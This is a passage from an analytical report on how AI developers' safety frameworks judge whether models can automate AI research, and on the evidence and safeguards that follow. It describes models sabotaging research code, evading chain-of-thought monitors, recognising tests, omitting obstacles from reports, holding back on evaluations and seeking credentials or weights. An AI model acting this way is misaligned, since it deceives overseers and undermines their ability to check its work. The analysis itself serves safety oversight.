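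All five tests give the model a definite goal. Writing a faster kernel is a level (a) task, and the three secondary tests resemble the directed experiments at (b). Research debugging comes closest to (c), because finding out why an experiment went wrong is part of a junior researcher's job. A model could do well on every test without being able to decide which experiments are worth running. This is not a serious flaw for this threshold, because a research engineer's assistant mostly gets its goals from someone else.

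None of the tests measures the model's impact on researchers, which matters more. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests are too few to give a good picture by themselves, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. The framework allows for this, since OpenAI bases its decisions on all the available evidence and not only on scores, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's experience.

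Mowshowitz takes the jump in the NanoGPT result as a sign of how quickly AI can go from helping a little with a task to helping a lot. If he is right, a low score today is poor evidence that a model will be safely below the threshold in a few months.

Other scores fell, and Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for not being curious enough about why. A newer and generally stronger model might do worse because of noise, because training for one skill weakened another, or because it held back. Only the third explanation would weaken any conclusion based on low scores. OpenAI could distinguish the three by repeating the tests and fine-tuning the model on the tasks where its score fell.

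### The rule-out for GPT-6.2 Sol

The shortage of tests is a bigger problem for Sol than for Astra. Strong results on a few tests, together with daily experience, can justify a precautionary High rating, but a rule-out requires tests that cover everything that might give a model the impact of a mid-career engineer.

OpenAI's other results also raise doubts about how different the two models are. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model for technical and other work. Mowshowitz notes that the gap is also very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though other tests show substantial differences.

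A researcher with a fixed budget could run about five copies of Sol for the price of one Astra. High is a threshold for impact, and the two models have the same impact if five copies of Sol help as much as one Astra. Sol would still be below High if research requires something extra copies can't supply, such as the ability to find a subtle fault in an experiment. OpenAI would have to test the models at equal cost to find out.

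The lower rating has little practical effect for now, because OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models. It would matter if OpenAI later used the rating to give Sol more freedom in its research.

### The threat model after inability

Once OpenAI could no longer claim that its best model was below High, it had to explain how a misaligned model might use its ability. Mowshowitz quotes two pathways from the card.

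In the first, the model corrupts research that later decisions rely on. It might alter evaluation code or results, generate unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI says this "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm". If it gets past automated checks and human review, it could compromise the research and safety measures behind future models.

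Suppose a model slips 20 flaws into a company's research code, and the company's checks catch each flaw 95% of the time. The company will almost certainly catch some of them, but there is a 64% chance that at least one gets past the checks, so catching the first flaw protects the company only if it then re-examines the model's earlier work. A model that planted a single flaw would have a 5% chance of success and would leave no other evidence.

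This is sabotage in the developer-led scenario, which does not require a runaway. By including this pathway, OpenAI in effect gives up premise 1 of the inability argument, that this route is dangerous only through runaway self-improvement. The pathway also does not depend on the High rating, since OpenAI's earlier models wrote research code too. At High, more of the research depends on the model, and its mistakes are harder to notice.

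The second pathway is unauthorised activity by research agents, which may be able to obtain credentials or model weights. An agent inside the company has much easier access to these than the model in the unauthorised scenario, which has to find its own chips. A company that gives agents broad access for legitimate research therefore removes some of the obstacles that made that scenario unlikely.

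### Safeguards and their weak points

Before OpenAI expanded Astra's internal use in Codex, its programming tool, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Control Room is a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misalignment. Bloomberg reported that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems earlier in the autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

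These measures go beyond the security controls the framework lists for High self-improvement. It is hard to tell how many of them are due to the self-improvement rating, because Astra's Critical cybersecurity rating would have warranted strong containment anyway.

Isolation and the ability to stop a task mainly protect against unauthorised activity. They protect less against corrupted research, because the researchers want the agent's results to leave the isolated environment and influence later work. The company depends on reviewers and monitors to notice corrupted results, and the card contains two findings that make this harder.

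Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that leaves out a failed check may not be deeply misaligned, but it gives the researcher a misleading account of the experiment, as in the first pathway. According to Infobae, OpenAI is investigating the cause.

In some tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But he expects that reading the reasoning will soon help little where it matters most, and he doubts that OpenAI's safeguards as a whole would be enough in the most serious cases.

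The safety of GPT-6.2 Astra's research work now depends mainly on this kind of control. The only inability OpenAI still claims for the model is that it has not reached Critical. The company could support the speed part of that claim with a record of how fast its models have improved, and its version of the Epoch index is a start. Mowshowitz thinks the index has too few data points to judge whether Astra is on the earlier trend or above it.

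## How Google DeepMind, other developers and regulators have worded the claim

Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI research before Anthropic or OpenAI had a separate threshold for it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* included machine learning research from the first version, in May 2024. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way if nobody took precautions.

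### Acceleration and automation

The framework has always had two levels for research. In 2024, a model reached the lower level if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher level if it could automate the whole research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour. In February 2025, Google removed the tripling example and applied the lower level to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially.

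Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), a model is now at the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. It is at the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

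Acceleration describes the speed of progress rather than an ability, so it isn't on the ladder. Automation belongs at (e), replacing a whole research team, but the word "any" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace at least one team or every team, and a model might be able to replace one team years before it could replace them all.

In 2024 the lower level concerned what a model could do, so Google could in principle check for it by testing the model before using it. Now the level is reached only if Google has used the model and progress has sped up. Ruling it out therefore describes only what has already happened, and can be correct even for a model that is about to double the company's rate of progress.

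Google also no longer says how much acceleration is too much. The old figure was fairly high. If computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress, tripling the algorithmic part doubles the total, which is close to Anthropic's present threshold. "Substantially" could mean a doubling or a 50% increase.

Google recommends level 3 on RAND's security scale for acceleration and level 4 for automation, because someone who stole a model able to replace researchers could quickly build much more powerful ones. It accepts less protection for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If so, tests of the model alone could miss the acceleration.

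### Alert thresholds and the tracked level

Below each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a model could reach the level before the next full assessment. Suppose a model at the automation level would score 80% on a set of tests, scores are rising by five points a month, and the next assessment is four months away. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 60%. Google's use of alert thresholds is meant to support premise 5, that the model stays incapable until the next assessment. The framework does not specify the scores, and Google may also base an alert on expert judgement.

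When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may be just to raise the alert threshold. A critic could object that this lets the company relax a threshold after a model has reached it. But some tests are much easier than the work they stand for, and a threshold that every new model reaches isn't useful either. Outsiders would need to see the reasons for each change to know whether Google had corrected a threshold that was too low or weakened a useful one.

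In version 3.1, Google also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks. The level in this area concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its surroundings and can get round basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had still called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory, whereas version 3.1 combined misalignment and machine learning research in one domain.

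A model reaches the tracked level as soon as Google can't rule out the danger, but it reaches the automation level only if it can do the work. The tracked level's stricter wording applies to stealth, which matters more for sabotage. The framework has no tracked level for research ability itself, so nothing in it corresponds to a junior researcher at (c).

### What follows from a rule-out

Google's policy makes an inability argument. It treats a model below every capability level as an acceptable risk because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. If a model reaches an AI research level, Google has to write a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or deploying it internally in a high-risk way.

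Google can continue developing the model without that judgement, but it needs adequate security for the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, has promised to halt development at its Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards. Google's exception matters because self-improvement would happen during further development. How much the exception allows depends largely on whether Google would count using a model to train its successor as a high-risk internal deployment.

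Google commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Staff could therefore use a model for research before it has been fully assessed. Google says it assesses various checkpoints during development, which reduces this risk, but the firm deadline is the external release.

One part of the framework deals well with the problem of elicitation. When assessing misuse, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own experience of speeding up research as evidence. Such evidence is hard for a model to fake, but outsiders can't reproduce it. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the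 new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### The verdicts on Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google judged in 2025 that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical level for machine learning research. Its main test was METR's RE-Bench, which can show that a model is weak at directed work, roughly (a) and (b), but provides little evidence of how much the model speeds up a company that uses it every day.

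For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, Google published a safety report of 217 pages. According to Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, it found a significant step up in capability and could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three levels:

- the critical level for cyberattacks
- the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because of biological information
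- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness

Neither research level is on that list of dangers Google could not exclude, which suggests that Google still considers Argon below both. The list doesn't show how far below, since it would leave out the automation level whether Argon were just under it or nowhere near it.

Google's evidence for this model includes a new assessment of how far AI has automated machine learning research inside Google DeepMind. That is the right thing to measure in the developer-led scenario. Mowshowitz sees the same move towards overall judgements at all three leading developers. He thinks such judgements work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe. So far, he has found the companies' practical decisions reasonable.

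Two of his other observations affect how much a low score for Argon would prove. The model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, though he finds mixed evidence on how this affects its results. When it has an incentive to, it can also often defeat monitors that read its reasoning, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. If Google can't rule out that Argon is stealthy enough to undermine oversight, premise 4 is harder to defend for any ability the model might hide. The case for letting it do research then has to rest partly on monitoring and on evidence about its aims.

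### What Google's leaders said in October 2026

In the same month, Google's executives were describing AI as a cause of faster progress. The company announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after Argon's wide release. At the time, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that its researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", according to the Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. He also said that Carbon had run for days on difficult engineering problems, such as finding the root cause of subtle bugs in large codebases. That is at least close to (b), if the model can do it reliably.

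Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further on the third-quarter earnings call, saying he expected the next twelve months to bring "continued acceleration because of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. He called Argon one of the most meaningful productivity boosts Google had seen in its software engineering.

This is hard to reconcile with confidently ruling out the acceleration level. If self-improvement will *continue* an acceleration, then Google has already used AI to speed up AI development, and the only open question is whether the speedup is substantial. Pichai may have meant less than that, since the term is loose and companies use earnings calls to encourage investors.

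The only figure from the call suggests a modest effect. Product teams working on Chrome, advertising and search used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. If AI researchers had gained as much, Kwa's simple formula implies that each would be about 16% more productive, and Greenblatt's rule implies that AI progress would be about 9% faster. The total effect of AI tools is probably larger, because these teams presumably used earlier models before Argon. Google could settle the matter by publishing a measurement like the one METR made at Anthropic.

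### Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI. Neither Meta's nor xAI's 2025 version had a threshold for AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. xAI addressed loss of control in its Risk Management Framework, but measured how often a model lies under pressure rather than what research it can do.

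A company that has set no threshold for automating AI research can't report that a model falls below it. If Meta reported that a model had passed every test in its framework, the result would not cover self-improvement and so should not reassure readers about it. xAI's honesty test could support an argument that a model is trustworthy, but not that it is unable to automate AI research, because a model can be honest on a benchmark and still be a very capable researcher. Either framework may later add a threshold, so it is worth checking again for each new model.

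### What public rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, comes closest to a request for evidence on this point. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models have to assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code also lists self-improvement and automating AI research among the capabilities they should consider when looking for sources of risk.

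The Code sets no threshold for those abilities, so each developer defines its own levels and the differences between companies remain. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. They can cover such a model's development, but they may not cover a model that the company keeps internal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

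California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, never mentions automated AI research, but it explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

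Those summaries could give officials early warning of an unreleased model that a company uses for research. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A developer could reasonably conclude that a faster research programme is not itself such a risk and leave it out of the summaries. The public would not find out either, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

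Therefore, neither set of rules requires a developer to publish how much AI has sped up its research. A developer that meets both could still base its claim on a threshold it chose itself.

### One model under three companies' thresholds

The same case can meet one company's threshold but not another's. The table applies the three companies' thresholds to three imaginary cases in which AI caused all of the increase in speed. The company expects further acceleration only in case C.

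- **Case A:** the model can do all the work of a junior researcher, level (c), and progress is 1.5 times as fast as before.
- **Case B:** the model can replace one research team at the same cost but not the others, and progress is 1.8 times as fast.
- **Case C:** the model can only run directed experiments, level (b), but the company uses so many copies that progress is 2.5 times as fast.

In case B, Anthropic could rule out its thresholds, while Google might have to declare its automation level reached. In case C, a model that is weaker at research than the one in case B meets Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's High threshold is the easiest to reach, so GPT-6.2 Astra is not necessarily a better researcher than Claude Mythos 5.2, even though OpenAI rated Astra High and Anthropic ruled out its thresholds for Mythos.

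| Threshold | Level on the ladder | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: could replace all researchers and engineers | (e) | Below | Below | Below |
| Anthropic: progress doubles, largely through automation | None | Below | Below | Reached |
| OpenAI High: as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | About (c) | Probably reached | Reached | Probably reached |
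| OpenAI Critical: superhuman researcher, or five times the 2024 speed | (f), or none | Below | Below | Below |
| Google acceleration: progress substantially faster | None | Unclear | Unclear | Probably reached |
| Google automation: could replace "any team" | (e) | Below | Reached if one team is enough | Below |

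## How long the claim stays true and what can replace it

Premise 5 of the inability argument is that the model stays incapable until the next assessment. To defend this premise, a developer has to estimate how many months of margin there are, allowing for measurement error.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures ability as a time horizon H and sets the threshold at a horizon T. If the horizon doubles every D months, the margin in months is

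margin = D × log₂(T/H)

If the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to recent measurements, and the threshold is four times the present horizon, then the margin is two doublings, or eight months. If the measured horizon may be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true margin is between one and three doublings, or four to twelve months, so a cautious developer has to plan for four months.

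The trend describes a company's best model at each date, since one model with fixed weights does not double its horizon every four months. The margin therefore starts to shrink when the tested model finishes training, because the company is already working on the next one. Suppose testing takes a month and staff then use the model for three months before the company releases it and publishes the rule-out:

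| True distance to the threshold | Margin when training ends | Margin left at publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the model's horizon | 4 months | None |
| 4 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 8 months |

An accelerating trend matters less than these delays. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the central margin would fall only from 8 months to 7.6.

Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that a delay of four months is realistic. METR saw data on three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had existed for more than three months, and Anthropic had finished two more and released none of the three. If Anthropic assessed models only before public release, it would have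 had no assessment of the models its staff were using.

Outside checks take even longer. METR's review of the August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but came out 16 weeks later. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would have almost doubled by then. METR's review of the February report came out in May, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR noted that the review did not apply to that model, because the report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

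Developers can shorten the gap by tying their testing schedule to progress. OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Lermen combines a seven-month doubling time for the world's AI computing capacity with an eight-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, which gives a doubling of effective compute about every 3.7 months. If one company's training followed the same trend, this schedule would fit within the four-month margin and leave about a week for testing.

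The schedule also has to cover internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its formal risk assessment to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases". By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process, in which a model must pass one safety review before staff use it for practical work and another before release.

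### How earlier forecasts turned out

A margin is reliable only if the forecast of progress behind it is accurate. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. If a developer had a margin equal to a year of progress at the old pace, it would last between nine and ten and a half months under Greenblatt's forecast, but just over six months at 1.9 times the old pace. Toby Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration would put the result close to the top of Greenblatt's range.

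In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a discussion site, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still prove correct.

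OpenAI, on the other hand, set a goal in autumn 2025 of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced in September 2026 that it had one. OpenAI judged its own success, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. These few cases are a limited track record, but none suggests that a developer can safely assume progress will be slower than the trend.

### Current forecasts and their conditions

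The shortest forecasts extend the recent acceleration. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year, provided that better models keep speeding up researchers by more and more. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Todd's forecast requires the last tasks to be no harder to automate than the first, which is doubtful if those last tasks include choosing research directions.

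In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts progress several months ahead of that timeline, and Cotra writes that a naive reading of it gives much earlier dates than the project's team has projected. Both comparisons concern the speed of progress, but the project's later milestones also require research ability. A company could be ahead on speed while its models still lacked the judgement to replace a research team.

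OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. The company also admits that it does not yet know how to do this safely.

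In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and he has since moved his estimate towards 2027. Lermen cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers who did not agree on when AI research would be automated, though 20 of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

More sceptical forecasters expect something to hold progress back. Ramez Naam, for example, thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. Lermen also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that slow experiments, limited data and hardware, or diminishing returns could prevent explosive growth. In an older and more cautious forecast, METR said that AI may match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months "in under a decade", if trends hold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives no earliest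 date, so it is compatible with both 2027 and the 2030s.

Medians and target dates are of limited use for a safety claim. A forecaster whose median is 2030 gives a 50% chance that the ability to automate AI research arrives earlier. A developer needs the earliest date with a non-negligible probability, which forecasters publish much less often.

### Evidence that the model is aligned

Once a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to automate AI research, it needs another reason to believe that the model will not cause a catastrophe. An advantage of relying on the model's failure in tests is that another team with access to the model can repeat the tasks and compare the scores. The alternatives differ in how easily another team can check them.

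A developer that relies on alignment has to show that the model will not misuse its research ability, even when it has no indication that it is being monitored. Good behaviour in a test is only weak evidence of this, just as failing a capability test is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. A single serious act of deception, however, proves that the model can't be fully trusted.

Good behaviour is even harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. Lermen reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being tested, misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, increased modestly. This suggests that at least some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the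 test.

Alignment evidence also goes out of date. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, was more deceptive than its predecessor. Developers therefore can't assume that a new model is as well aligned as the one before it. They also can't rely on automated research to supply the missing evidence in time. Lermen argues that AI will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability gains are easier to score.

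For now, alignment evidence is much harder to check than a failed test, and OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

### Safeguards on the model's research work

A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that they would work against a misaligned model this capable. The safeguards have to stop the model from accessing systems it should not touch and from corrupting the research it is supposed to do.

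The first job is easier to check. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated training environments and reach the internet. Independent testers could repeat this test if the company gave them access. If the attacking models fail, the developer again has to ask whether they tried. Using human attackers and other companies' models as well would therefore strengthen the evidence.

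Checking research output is harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing", partly because models can now complete some complex tasks without writing their reasoning down. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking a process after its first few results prove correct. Planting errors can show how many of them reviewers catch, but a misaligned model might leave subtler ones.

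OpenAI has begun to describe what a full argument of this kind would contain. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

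OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover technical safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Clymer and colleagues' opposing "risk case" has the same purpose. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the safety case triggers plans to pause all affected training.

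IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under one of its guidelines, OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading answers, so that it can remove the effects. Without such records, a company that discovered misalignment in one model would not know which later models that model had influenced.

Mowshowitz thinks the list would be a large improvement but not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced model. He worries that listing risks one by one may miss some. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's aims as well as about the safeguards.

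Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published such guidelines, and auditors with access can check whether it follows them. People still have to judge whether the safeguards would withstand a model's persistent attempts to bypass them.

### A slower pace of development

Slowing AI development keeps an inability claim true for longer and leaves more time to develop the alternatives. In the earlier example, if the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the central margin would rise from eight months to 16 and the lowest margin from four to eight. A one-off delay has a smaller effect. Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run from November to January adds at most two months, and the company can keep improving existing models in the meantime.

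METR found that developers' early safety policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were insufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and relied instead on publishing risk reports. Under the old commitment, a developer had to stop if it could neither rule out a danger nor guard against it. With a risk report, the developer must explain why the risk is acceptable, and readers have to judge the explanation.

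METR's reviews suggest that this is difficult even with privileged access. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. The private version of Anthropic's August report was less certain than the public one that progress had not yet doubled in speed, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, closer to a doubling than readers of the public version could have known. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two.

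In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic also committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. Most of METR's data came from before the essay, so its finding of a doubling does not show that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

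A developer that relies on the pace of progress has to show that its internal progress has slowed enough for people to check each successor model. Fewer releases do not show this. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to train the same base model further. Because progress is measurable, a claim about pace could become almost as easy to check as a failed test, but only for evaluators who can see unreleased models. METR described its flow of information at Anthropic as "relatively narrow", and the company refused a few of METR's requests for data.

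A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reported on 1 December that OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests judging progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish how its own scores have changed. Outsiders could compare companies' scores if every company used the same text and included its internal models. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first limit should be.
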